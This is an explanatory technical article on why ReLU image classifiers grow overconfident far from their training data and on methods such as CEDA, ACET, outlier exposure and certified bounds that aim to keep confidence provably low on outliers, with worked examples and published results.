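# Training classifiers to give provably low confidence far from the training data

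## What is confidence, and what could a guarantee about it say?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Most current ones are neural networks, which compute their output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training on labelled examples adjusts the weights, the numbers used in those steps, until the network gets most of the labels right. Along with its label, the network outputs a percentage, which users tend to read as how sure it is. That percentage can be close to 100% for a picture that belongs to none of the classes. Since 2018, several research groups, above all Matthias Hein's at the University of Tübingen, have looked for ways to train or rebuild classifiers so that the percentage provably stays low on such pictures.

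### From logits to confidence

For each class the network computes a raw score, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so for K classes with logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ the probability of class k is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{e^{f_1} + \dots + e^{f_K}}.$$

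Confidence is the largest of these K probabilities. Suppose a classifier with the classes dog, cat and horse computes the logits 4, 1 and 0 for a photograph. Raising e to each logit gives 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 58.3, gives probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The classifier labels the photograph "dog" with 93.6% confidence.

Confidence depends only on the gaps between logits. Adding 100 to all three changes nothing, while doubling them to 8, 2 and 0 doubles the gaps and raises confidence to 99.7%, with the classes in the same order as before. Three equal logits give each class 33.3%, which is the lowest possible confidence for three classes because K probabilities that add up to 1 cannot all be below 1/K. The minimum is therefore 10% for a ten-class classifier and 1% for a hundred-class classifier.

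### Outliers and rejection

In-distribution data are inputs of the kind the classifier learned to label. An outlier, or out-of-distribution input, belongs to none of its classes. *Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey by Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), distinguishes near outliers, whose true class resembles a known one, from far outliers, which look nothing like the training data. Softmax probabilities always add up to 1 over the known classes, so the output can indicate an outlier only by spreading the probability thinly across them. Ordinary training does little to encourage this. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) showed a photograph of a chimpanzee to a normally trained classifier. The classifier's ten classes include dogs and ships but no apes, and it returned one of the ten labels with high confidence.

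If confidence does drop on outliers, the operator can easily reject them by picking a threshold, accepting every prediction above it and sending the rest elsewhere. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives the examples of a car that switches to redundant sensors and a diagnosis system that refers cases to a doctor. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) suggests that other systems might hand control to a human operator or enter a "safe state". It also points out that nobody knows in advance which unknown inputs will turn up, so a method that works only on the outliers its designers had in mind is of little use. One could set a threshold on other scores, but confidence is easy to interpret and, according to the same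 paper, does no worse than the alternatives.

### Perturbation balls, and why a failed attack proves nothing

A classifier that has low confidence on an outlier may become confident after a small change to it. An adversarial perturbation is a change computed deliberately to alter a network's output, usually one too small for a person to notice. Here the attacker starts with an outlier and tries to raise the network's confidence until the outlier passes for in-distribution. The methods in question don't address the reverse attack, which makes a legitimate input look like an outlier, or attacks that swap one class label for another. Meinke and colleagues exclude these because robustness around in-distribution inputs is known to reduce accuracy.

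To make "small" precise, researchers fix a perturbation ball, the set of all inputs within a stated distance of a given one. In the l-infinity ball of radius epsilon, each pixel value may change by at most epsilon, independently of the others. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the changed values must stay in that range. For small colour photographs the usual epsilon is 0.01, about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. For black-and-white digits, Bitterwolf and colleagues use 0.3, which allows clearly visible changes.

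Outlier exposure is a training method that shows the network many unrelated photographs and penalises high confidence on them. It lowered the network's confidence on the original chimpanzee picture, but an attack within the 0.01 ball raised it again without visibly changing the animal.

An attack searches the ball for a point where the classifier's confidence is high. It computes in which direction each pixel should move to raise the confidence, takes a small step, moves the result back into the ball if it has left, and repeats this hundreds of times, often from several starting points. The classifier outputs the confidence the attack finds at some point in the ball, so the true maximum is at least that high, but the attack doesn't show how much higher it could be. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so the ball around it has 2 to the power 3,072 corners, a 925-digit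 number and far too many for any search to check.

Outliers make the search harder still. Training for low confidence flattens the network's output around them, sometimes so completely that the computed direction is exactly zero and the attack can't move. Bitterwolf and colleagues found this with digit classifiers, and had to start the attack from contrast-enhanced copies and from images that had already fooled other models. Without the second group, some classifiers would have looked far more robust than they were. The ATOM paper overestimated robustness even more. It reported near-perfect resistance to perturbations of 8/255 (about 0.031) for models trained with its own method, which mines difficult outliers, and with an older method, ACET. When Meinke and colleagues attacked four of these models with better-adapted searches and a radius of only 0.01, three of them had almost no robustness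 left.

A certificate is a proved upper limit on the confidence anywhere in the ball, though the true maximum may be lower. It is calculated for the whole ball at once, so no attack within the ball can produce a higher confidence, including attacks nobody has invented yet. For one of their classifiers, Bitterwolf and colleagues certified that no image in the 0.01 ball around the chimpanzee gets a confidence above 22.7%, where the lowest possible confidence is 10%.

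### What a proof can cover

"Provably low confidence" has meant at least three different things in this literature, and they are easy to run together.

Under an asymptotic guarantee, confidence tends to 1/K as all of an input's values are multiplied by a factor that grows without limit. Meinke and colleagues prove this for their classifier, under a condition that held in every case they checked. Hein and colleagues had shown that the confidence of ordinary ReLU networks (built from units that output max(0, t)) instead tends to 100% in almost every direction. An asymptotic guarantee doesn't bound confidence at any particular distance. With ten classes, confidence could stay at 99% until the input is a million times its original size and still tend to 10% afterwards. Since pixel values can't exceed 1, nearly all of these scaled inputs are not images.

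A distance guarantee names the point from which confidence is low. Hein and colleagues prove one for radial basis function networks, an older design in which every training example contributes a bump to each logit and the bump fades with distance. Write r for the distance from an input to the nearest training example, γ for how quickly the bumps fade, and α for the largest total difference between two classes' bump heights. Every class probability then differs from 1/K by at most

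$$\frac{e^{s}-1}{K}, \qquad \text{where } s = \alpha\, e^{-\gamma r^2}.$$

This margin shrinks towards zero as r grows, so we can choose a tolerable margin and solve for the distance that guarantees it. It shrinks because the bumps nearly vanish far from all the examples, which makes the logits, and therefore the probabilities, nearly equal. With ten classes, γ = 1 and α = 10, an input at least 2.16 units from all the training data gets a confidence of 11% or less. At shorter distances, the margin soon becomes too wide to rule out any level of confidence. This is a serious limitation for photographs, because a picture of an unfamiliar animal may be close to pictures of familiar ones when distance is measured by differences between pixels.

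The certificate for the chimpanzee is a ball guarantee, which gives an upper bound on the confidence at every point within epsilon of one given input. Such a bound can hold right beside the training data, where the other guarantees no longer hold, but it covers only that ball. The next image needs its own calculation, and the resulting bound may be 100%, which rules nothing out. Good certificates on many test images therefore don't guarantee low confidence on the next outlier.

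None of these proofs implies that a prediction is correct. A classifier can call a cat a dog with 99% confidence without violating any of them. They also don't imply that the classifier is useful, since one that outputs exactly 1/K for every input satisfies all three but can't label anything. Any sensible measurement therefore has to compare confidence on outliers with confidence on ordinary inputs.

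### Four measures

The standard comparison is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random in-distribution input gets higher confidence than a random outlier. Perfect separation scores 100% and random guessing 50%.

Worst-case AUC replaces each outlier with the most confident point in the ball around it and leaves the in-distribution inputs unchanged. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network of realistic size, so papers report an upper and a lower bound. Adversarial AUC uses the highest confidence an attack found for each outlier. It is an upper bound because a better attack might find a higher one. Guaranteed AUC is a lower bound because it uses the certified upper limit on each outlier's confidence.

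Five images are enough to work through the arithmetic. The numbers are invented, for a classifier that knows dogs but neither wolves nor chimpanzees.

| Image | Confidence | After attack | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog A (in-distribution) | 99% | – | – |
| Dog B (in-distribution) | 90% | – | – |
| Dog C (in-distribution) | 60% | – | – |
| Chimpanzee (outlier) | 30% | 65% | 75% |
| Wolf (outlier) | 70% | 85% | 100% |

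Three dogs and two outliers make six pairs. All three dogs score above the chimpanzee's 30% and two score above the wolf's 70%, so the AUC is 5/6, or 83%. After the attack, two dogs score above the chimpanzee and two above the wolf, so the adversarial AUC is 4/6, or 67%. Against the certified limits, two dogs still score above the chimpanzee but none scores above the wolf, so the guaranteed AUC is 2/6, or 33%. The worst-case AUC is between 33% and 67%.

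In use, though, an operator has to choose one threshold. The false positive rate at 95% is the share of outliers that pass when the threshold is set to let 95% of in-distribution inputs through. With only three dogs, that means letting all of them through, so the threshold is 60%. The wolf passes and the chimpanzee does not, so the rate is 50%. After the attack both pass and the rate is 100%, and it is also 100% with the certified limits. This is a harsher test than AUC, which still counts the pairs in which dog A or B has higher confidence than an outlier, even when dog C has lower confidence than both outliers.

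A method without certificates gets a guaranteed AUC of 0, because the only upper limit anyone can state for its confidence is 100%. Standard software counts a tie as half a win, which would give an AUC of 50% to a useless classifier whose confidence is always 1/K. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore also define a conservative version in which ties count for nothing, and report that the two versions agree for their own models. A guaranteed AUC near 50% does not mean the classifier is guessing, because the calculation uses worst-case confidence only for the outliers.

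### The image sets

Nearly all the evidence comes from a few public collections. MNIST consists of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 of them for training. *EMNIST* (Cohen, Afshar and colleagues, 2017) converted handwritten letters from the same original archive to the same format. This makes the letters awkward outliers for a digit classifier, because some examples of "l" and "i" are indistinguishable from a 1. *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Netzer, Wang and colleagues, 2011) introduced SVHN, which also contains digits, but in colour photographs of house numbers.

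CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. CIFAR-100 holds the same number in a hundred classes. Experimenters often train on one and use the other as outliers, but some of these outliers closely resemble the training classes. In *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, for example, Krizhevsky defines "truck" to exclude pickup trucks, which are a class in CIFAR-100.

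Restricted ImageNet is the usual dataset for larger images. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) introduced it because adversarial training on the full ImageNet was too demanding. It merges some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad animal groups, and the "dog" group contains 118 of them. The remaining ImageNet images can serve as training outliers, on which a classifier learns to keep its confidence low.

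80 Million Tiny Images long filled that role for the CIFAR sets. It was a collection of images scraped from the web and sorted by dictionary nouns, and both CIFAR sets were drawn from it. *Large image datasets* (2020), an audit by Prabhu and Birhane, found slurs and other offensive terms among its categories. MIT took the collection offline in the summer of 2020 and asked researchers to delete their copies. In a statement reprinted by The Next Web (2020), its creators explained that there were too many images, and each was too small, for people to inspect them by hand. Meinke and colleagues switched to OpenImages. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) describes the fourth version, which has 9.2 million Flickr photographs under a Creative Commons licence, gathered without a predefined list of classes.

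With CIFAR-10 as the training task and CIFAR-100 as the test outliers, outlier exposure reached an AUC of 96.1% when its training outliers came from Tiny Images and 91.1% when they came from OpenImages. The first score is probably higher partly because Tiny Images and CIFAR-100 have a common origin, so scores from before and after the withdrawal of Tiny Images are not directly comparable.

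## Why do standard networks grow more confident far from their data?

Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network's confidence tends to 100% as an input moves away from the training data in almost every direction. Their proof relies only on the network being piecewise linear with finitely many pieces.

### Linear pieces

A ReLU network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants, and passes the results to its units. A unit leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so for any given input, every unit is either on or off.

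Now change the input a little, so that no unit switches. The units that are on copy their numbers and the units that are off output zero, which means that the layers together do nothing but multiply and add. All those steps collapse into one, and the logit of class k becomes

$$f_k(x) = \langle v_k, x \rangle + a_k.$$

Here $v_k$ is a list of weights, one for each input value, and the brackets mean that we multiply matching entries and add up the products. The lists for all the classes are the rows of a matrix V. (Strictly speaking the function is affine, because of the constant $a_k$, but most people call it linear.)

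The same V and the same constants hold for every input with the same pattern of on and off units. These inputs form a region that has flat sides and is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A network with N such units has at most 2^N patterns, so the number of regions is finite, though it can be enormous. This is still true with convolutions, skip connections, average or max pooling, and the leaky ReLU, a variant that shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero.

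The smallest useful example has one input x, one unit and two classes. The logit of class A is max(0, x) and the logit of class B is always 0. For positive x, the gap between the logits is x, and confidence is $1/(1+e^{-x})$.

| x | Logit gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73.1% |
| 5 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 10 | 99.995% |

Suppose all the training data lay between −1 and 1. The network's confidence never exceeds 73.1% in that range, but it is nearly 100% at x = 10. For negative x, the unit is off, so both logits are 0 and confidence stays at 50% at any distance from the data.

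### Why confidence tends to 100%

Theorem 3.1 of Hein and colleagues extends the example to any number of inputs, layers and classes. Multiplying an input x by a growing factor λ moves it outwards along a ray from the origin. If no two rows of V are identical in any region, then for almost every x, the confidence at λx tends to 100% as λ grows without limit.

The proof first shows that the ray eventually stays in one region. Each region is convex, so it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, and the ray can't leave it and come back. There are finitely many regions, so the ray can change regions only finitely many times.

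In that last region V and the constants no longer change, so the gap between the logits of classes k and l is

$$f_k(\lambda x) - f_l(\lambda x) = \lambda\, \langle v_k - v_l, x \rangle + a_k - a_l.$$

Let k be the class with the largest $\langle v_k, x \rangle$. Its logit grows fastest along the ray, so its lead over every other class increases in proportion to λ, and the constants soon become negligible.

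What remains is to put the gaps into the softmax function. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by $e^{f_k}$ gives

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k} e^{-(f_k - f_l)}}.$$

Every gap in the sum tends to infinity, so every term tends to 0 and $p_k$ tends to 1.

"Almost every" excludes directions in which two classes tie for the fastest growth. Two classes with different rows tie only on a flat slice of the input space that has no volume, and there are finitely many such slices. If the rows are identical, the tie can fill a whole region, as it does for negative x in the small example, where both rows are zero. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine normal training producing this in a network whose output isn't constant anyway, and they know of no way to enforce it. The proof needs less than they assume, because two classes can share a row without affecting the outcome if another class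 grows faster than both.

The distance at which confidence becomes high depends on the weights, so the theorem does not specify it. The winning class is the one whose logit has the steepest slope in a region whose outer part contains no training data, and the theorem does not show that this class is meaningfully related to the input.

### Why adjusting the output does not help

Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence on ordinary inputs, divides all the logits by a fixed number T before the softmax. A T above 1 lowers confidence by shrinking the gaps between logits, but a gap that grows without limit still grows without limit after the division. In the small example, T = 10 lowers the confidence at x = 10 to 73.1%, but confidence reaches 99.995% again by x = 100. The same T also lowers the confidence at x = 1, where the network has data, to 52.5%.

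With only two classes, temperature scaling can't improve the AUC, because it changes the confidence values but not their order. An outlier that ranked above an ordinary input still does. A further problem with ODIN, a detection method that combines temperature scaling with a small change to the input, is that the change moves the input in the direction that raises confidence, as Hein and colleagues point out.

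A reject option fails because confidence exceeds any threshold below 100% far enough along the ray. A rule that also rejected inputs with logit gaps larger than any in the training data would catch inputs that far out, so Hein and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they conclude that techniques working on the classifier's output cannot identify them. The rule would still miss every outlier whose gaps are of ordinary size. The usual methods don't include such an upper limit because they always treat higher confidence as better.

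Hein and colleagues thought that only a change of architecture would really solve the problem. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) instead treats the weights as uncertain, which lowers the limit that confidence approaches far from the data.

### A classifier whose confidence fades

The softmax function alone does not make standard networks more confident far from their training data. Radial basis function networks also use it, and their confidence decreases with distance from the data, as the previous section showed.

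Theorem 3.2 gives the distance needed for a chosen tolerance ε. With r still the distance to the nearest training example, and γ and α as before, every class probability lies within ε of 1/K as soon as

$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma} \log\left(\frac{\alpha}{\log(1 + K\varepsilon)}\right).$$

The distance increases very slowly as the tolerance shrinks. In the earlier ten-class example, 2.16 units were enough to limit confidence to 11%, and 2.63 units are enough to limit it to 10.1%, which is ten times closer to the uniform 10%. In a ReLU network the logit gap grows in proportion to distance, whereas here it shrinks faster than exponentially. Hein and colleagues described proving a comparable result for a class of neural networks as a very important open problem.

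### What the theorem leaves open for images

The theorem doesn't apply directly to images because pixel values are bounded, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the inputs in their scaling experiment fell outside the permitted range. The mechanism may also operate within that range if an unusual image falls in a region that extends away from the data, but the theorem doesn't prove that it does.

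Some evidence suggests that networks can instead become less confident far from their data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is close to the best prediction a network could make without using the input. For a classifier trained on ten equally common classes, that would be about 10% for each class, which is the low confidence one would want on such inputs.

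The two findings are compatible, since one is a tendency seen in experiments and the other is a limit approached only when inputs can grow without bound. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, attribute the difference to the setting: high-dimensional inputs, layers that keep activations bounded, and a softmax output that can't diverge. The softmax doesn't rule out overconfidence, though, because a probability can still reach 100%. One has to measure whether a given image classifier is overconfident on a given kind of novel picture.

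### Patient records and other unbounded inputs

Values in a table often have no fixed upper limit. A change of units or a recording error can multiply one of them by ten or a thousand while the rest of the record stays normal. Theorem 3.1 covers scaling all the values together, but *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) proves that scaling a single one is enough.

The result holds only if the classes respond differently to that value. If a boundary between two classes runs exactly parallel to the value's axis, moving along the axis doesn't change the gap between them. Ulmer and Cinà expect this to be rare. In a two-dimensional example of theirs, about 6.3% of the plotted points, all in one outer region, lay where some logit didn't respond to one of the inputs.

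They also studied groups of networks whose predictions are averaged, including ensembles (several networks trained separately) and dropout sampling, which runs one network repeatedly with random units switched off. Under similar conditions, four common measures of uncertainty all settle at fixed values as the input moves outwards, though these values need not indicate certainty. If two networks each assign 100% confidence to a different class, the average is 50% for each class, and if they agree, it is 100% for the class they share. In both cases the measure stops changing with distance, so it can't reliably distinguish a very strange input from a familiar one.

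The failure that Ulmer and Cinà explained had already appeared in hospital data. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained models to predict from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care whether the patient would die in hospital. They then multiplied one randomly chosen feature by factors of up to 10,000. Most methods got worse at detecting the altered inputs as the factor increased, and ended up well below random guessing.

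In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) repeated the test with newer networks, averaging over 100 choices of feature. The table gives the AUC for telling original from corrupted records in eICU, a dataset of patient records from many American hospitals. The first three rows use the network's confidence, and the last uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the network's internal representation of a patient is from those of the training patients.

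| Network and score | Feature × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReLU network, confidence | 40.5% | 27.1% | 14.2% |
| Residual network, confidence | 49.4% | 35.1% | 16.8% |
| Transformer, confidence | 50.9% | 55.8% | 71.3% |
| Residual network, Mahalanobis distance | 74.4% | 88.9% | 91.3% |

An AUC of 14.2% means that the corrupted record received the higher confidence in about six comparisons out of seven. Temperature scaling left the plain network at 40.4%, 27.0% and 14.0%, as expected in a task with two classes. A simple range check would catch many values that are a thousand times too large, so the experiment is more a clean test of the mechanism than a model of hospital practice.

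The plain network was also overconfident on real patients. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained it on MIMIC-IV, another intensive-care collection, and used eICU patients as outliers, confidence reached an AUC of only 13.4%. When they swapped the two collections, the AUC was 51.2%. They suggest that the greater variety of hospitals in eICU reduces overconfidence.

The theorem is much less relevant to patients who differ from the training group only in age or ethnicity, because they lie among the training data and the theorem is about inputs far from it. In eICU, nearly every method was close to guessing on these groups, including methods that model the data directly instead of relying on a classifier's confidence. Ulmer and colleagues had found the same for most of their clinical groups. The main exception was newborns, who differed from the training patients in more features than any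 other group.

Time is another unbounded input, and a range check can't sensibly reject future dates. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, trained a ReLU network on brain scans taken between 2005 and 2008. From a scan and its date, the network predicts one of three stages: normal, mildly impaired or Alzheimer's disease. They prove that moving the date alone drives confidence to 100%. Because the scan stays fixed, its contribution to the first layer is constant, and the network can be treated as a ReLU network with time as its only input. Their statement needs the extra condition that Ulmer and Cinà impose, since a network that ignores the date has the same confidence at every date.

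The network's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its share of correct answers, was 0.10 on test scans from the training period. The error rose to 0.52 on scans from 2016 to 2022 and 0.55 on later scans, though there were only 11 of those.

Hoffmann and Klein say that the limit is already reached at practical horizons, such as a few years beyond the data, but their averages support a weaker claim. On the 2016 to 2022 scans, the network's macro-F1 score, an average of accuracy-like scores over the three classes, was 6%, so at most 18% of its answers can have been right. Adding the calibration error of 0.52 puts its average confidence at no more than about 70%. That is far too high for a classifier that is wrong so often, but well short of 100%. Some of the increase in calibration error must also come from the drop in accuracy, which would widen the gap between confidence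 and accuracy even if confidence had stayed the same.

### Other activations and normalisation

Many current networks use GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, so they don't have exact linear pieces. Ulmer and Cinà left this case open. Rocha and colleagues trained small GELU networks to reproduce x² between −3 and 3, and in 14 of 15 cases the output grew without limit on both sides. A single GELU unit flattens out on one side, but the networks contained some units that flatten out on the left and others that flatten out on the right, so some units kept growing in each direction.

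These networks predicted a number rather than a class, but the argument for ReLU carries over with little change. For large inputs of either sign, the output of a GELU approaches that of a ReLU. Along a ray, the output of every unit in every layer therefore approaches a straight line. If one class's logit has the largest slope, confidence in that class tends to 100%, as with ReLU. Sigmoid units have bounded outputs, so the logits and the confidence level off instead.

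The effect of a normalisation layer depends on its type. Batch normalisation uses averages stored during training, so at test time it only multiplies by and adds fixed numbers, and the network stays piecewise linear. The residual network in the hospital benchmark had batch normalisation and failed almost as badly as the plain one.

Layer normalisation computes the mean and standard deviation of a layer's values separately for each input, then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. This removes most of the effect of scaling. If every path through the network passes through such a layer, the logits are bounded for any fixed set of weights, because the normalised values are bounded and the rest of the network applies a fixed calculation to them.

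Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved a bound on the output of networks with layer normalisation that depends on the training data instead of the final weights. The bound applies to the average output over random starting weights, for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence with squared error. They also showed that without layer normalisation, some training sets make this average unbounded. The result depends on the training process because, as they proved, there may be no single bound for all the weight settings that fit the data equally well, even with layer normalisation. Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, which the proof doesn't cover.

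Even where it holds, a bound on the logits guarantees little about confidence. It stops confidence from converging to 100%, but a gap of 10 between two logits already gives 99.995%, and the result doesn't force the logits of different classes closer together. The transformer in the hospital benchmark is consistent with this. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attribute its better scores to attention, but transformers normally also contain layer normalisation, and the benchmark doesn't separate the effects of the two. On a two-dimensional toy problem, they found that a transformer's confidence fell with distance from the data in some directions and rose in others.

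## What does training on noise and on worst-case noise achieve?

Because images have bounded pixel values, training can try to lower confidence on unfamiliar images without changing the network's architecture. Hein and colleagues proposed two such methods in the same paper as their theorem. CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation) shows the network noise images during training and penalises its confidence on them. ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training) searches near each noise image for the point where the network is most confident and applies the penalty there.

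### Noise or photographs as training outliers

Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, averaged over the N training examples. CEDA adds a second term:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\max_k \log p_k(z)\Big]$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct label of training image $x_i$, z is a random noise image, $\mathbb{E}_z$ is the average over such images, and λ is the penalty's weight. The second term is the average log confidence on noise, which is smallest when every class has probability 1/K. Hein and colleagues set λ to 1 by filling half of each training batch with noise.

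Half of the noise images are training images with their pixels shuffled, and the other half consist of random values. Blurring both kinds gives the noise larger light and dark patches, and stretching the contrast afterwards restores the full range. Such an image has practically no chance of showing a digit or a dog, so low confidence on noise doesn't conflict with correct labelling. The method also requires no assumptions about which outliers will turn up later.

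Outlier exposure, which another group developed at about the same time, uses photographs from large public collections instead. In the version that Meinke and colleagues train, the penalty for an outlier z is

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(z).$$

The outlier exposure penalty has the same minimum as CEDA's, but it acts more strongly on an outlier that the network already classifies with high confidence. As the winning logit rises, the CEDA penalty grows at a rate of one minus the confidence, which is almost zero when confidence is close to 100%. The outlier exposure penalty grows at a rate of confidence minus 1/K, which at that confidence is about 0.9 for ten classes. Gradient descent uses these rates to adjust the weights, so CEDA's penalty has little effect where the network is most overconfident.

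With CIFAR-10 as the training task and OpenImages as the source of outliers, outlier exposure raised the AUC on SVHN from 93.8% to 97.3%, on photographs of classrooms from 93.1% to 100.0%, and on CIFAR-100 only from 90.0% to 91.1%. Accuracy was 94.9%, compared with 95.0% for ordinary training. But an attack within the 0.01 ball reduced the AUC on all three sets to below 3%.

Outlier exposure can also lower accuracy in ways that the standard test set doesn't measure. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compares two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one trained with outlier exposure, on inputs with covariate shift, meaning pictures that belong to the known classes but look different from the training pictures. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on these inputs by more than 10%. It improved detection on most outlier sets with new classes, but not on MNIST digits, which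 look very different from the photographs used as training outliers.

### The search inside ACET

A network can have low confidence on every noise image it has seen and high confidence right beside them, because no finite sample covers the whole space. ACET therefore replaces the CEDA penalty with the highest log confidence in a ball around each noise image:

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\max_{\|u-z\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \max_k \log p_k(u)\Big].$$

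For every batch, training runs an attack on the noise images. The attack takes 40 gradient steps towards higher confidence, each changing a pixel by 0.0075, which is just enough for a pixel to move from the centre of the ball to its edge at epsilon = 0.3. The image with the highest confidence then replaces the original noise in the penalty, and training updates the weights to lower the confidence there.

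A radius of 0.3 is very large for colour images. A ball of that size around a photograph could include pictures of something else, and a penalty there might reduce accuracy. Around noise, the ball contains almost nothing recognisable, and the altered noise images that Hein and colleagues print don't visibly resemble the training classes. The search for worst-case noise accounts for most of the computation in ACET. Counting one gradient computation per image and step, an ACET batch takes about twenty times as much work as a CEDA batch.

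### The 2019 results

Hein and colleagues trained a plain, a CEDA and an ACET network on each of four datasets. All the networks used weight decay, which keeps the weights small and by itself reduces overconfidence. Their test errors were similar.

| Training set | Plain | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.51% | 0.74% | 0.66% |
| SVHN | 3.53% | 3.50% | 3.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.87% | 8.87% | 8.44% |
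| CIFAR-100 | 31.97% | 32.74% | 32.24% |

The paper concludes that the methods don't impair performance on the original task. That is fair for SVHN and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, CEDA made nearly 50% more errors than the plain network, although both error rates are tiny, and on CIFAR-100 its accuracy was about three quarters of a percentage point lower. The paper reports no error bars, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

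These are the CIFAR-10 networks' mean confidences on different kinds of image. "Adversarial noise" is noise after a 200-step attack within the 0.3 ball, five times as many steps as in training.

| Images | Plain | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Adversarial noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| SVHN | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
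| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |

CEDA reached the lowest possible confidence on fresh noise, but the attack raised it to 98.5%. ACET's confidence stayed near the minimum under the same attack, and its AUC on adversarial noise was 99.9%, compared with 3.2% for CEDA. SVHN and CIFAR-100 networks showed the same pattern. On MNIST, however, CEDA kept confidence on adversarial noise at 10.2%, slightly better than ACET's 16.2%.

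ACET helped less on real photographs that resembled the training images. On SVHN, confidence fell steeply, and the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate dropped from 78.3% for the plain network to 11.8% with ACET. On CIFAR-100, that rate barely changed, from 71.5% to 71.1%. Digit classifiers showed a similar pattern. ACET lowered their mean confidence on pictures of clothing from 65.4% to 23.9%, but on handwritten letters only from 82.1% to 75.2%.

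The classroom photographs were far from the house-number training set and close to CIFAR-10. ACET cut confidence on them from 72.2% to 14.8% in the network trained on house numbers, but raised it slightly in the network trained on CIFAR-10.

*RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) gives a simplified explanation of why distant training outliers help so little with close ones. Suppose the known data cluster around 0 on a line and the training outliers around 10. The best boundary between them is at 5, so a new outlier at 4 is classified as known. If the training outliers were around 6 instead, the boundary would be at 3 and the new outlier would be detected. For Gaussian clusters and small perturbations, the paper proves that the error under attack grows as the training outliers move further out.

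Deep networks don't have a single straight boundary, but experiments with them agree with the theorem. Each experiment treated one CIFAR-10 class as known and the other nine as outliers, and trained a detector adversarially. This was repeated for every class. With Gaussian noise as training outliers, the AUC was 64.4% without an attack and 15.2% under attack. With ImageNet photographs, it was 87.3% without an attack and 69.3% under attack. The noise was not blurred as it is in CEDA, so these results test CEDA only indirectly.

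ACET also lowered confidence on adversarial images, which Hein and colleagues hadn't planned. When they altered ordinary CIFAR-10 test images to make the classifier mislabel them, mean confidence was 100.0% for the plain network and 63.3% for the ACET network, which had never seen such images in training. But the AUC for telling altered images from unaltered ones was 51.2%, no better than guessing, compared with 77.8% on SVHN. The lower confidence could also be due to a weak attack, and they tried only one.

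### Inputs scaled until the network is sure

ACET networks are still ReLU networks, so their confidence must approach 100% along almost every ray from the origin. To measure how far out this happens, Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random noise images by a growing factor until confidence reached 99.9%. The table gives the median factor over 10,000 images.

| Training set | Plain | ACET |
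|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3,000,000,000,000,000 |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

ACET pushed the region of high confidence outwards on three of the four datasets but never removed it. Even on MNIST, scaling images by a factor of about three million billion still led to high confidence. On CIFAR-100 the median factor did not change, although ACET kept confidence on adversarial noise down to 1.3%. Both results are possible because the penalty applies only to images with permitted pixel values, and scaled images soon leave that range.

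Hein and colleagues then set every value above 1 in the scaled images to 1, which brought the images back into the permitted range. The plain networks gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of these images on every dataset. This shows that the overconfidence also occurs on inputs within the permitted range. Networks trained with ACET gave more than 95% confidence to 0.0% of the images on MNIST and CIFAR-100, 3.4% on CIFAR-10 and 50.2% on SVHN.

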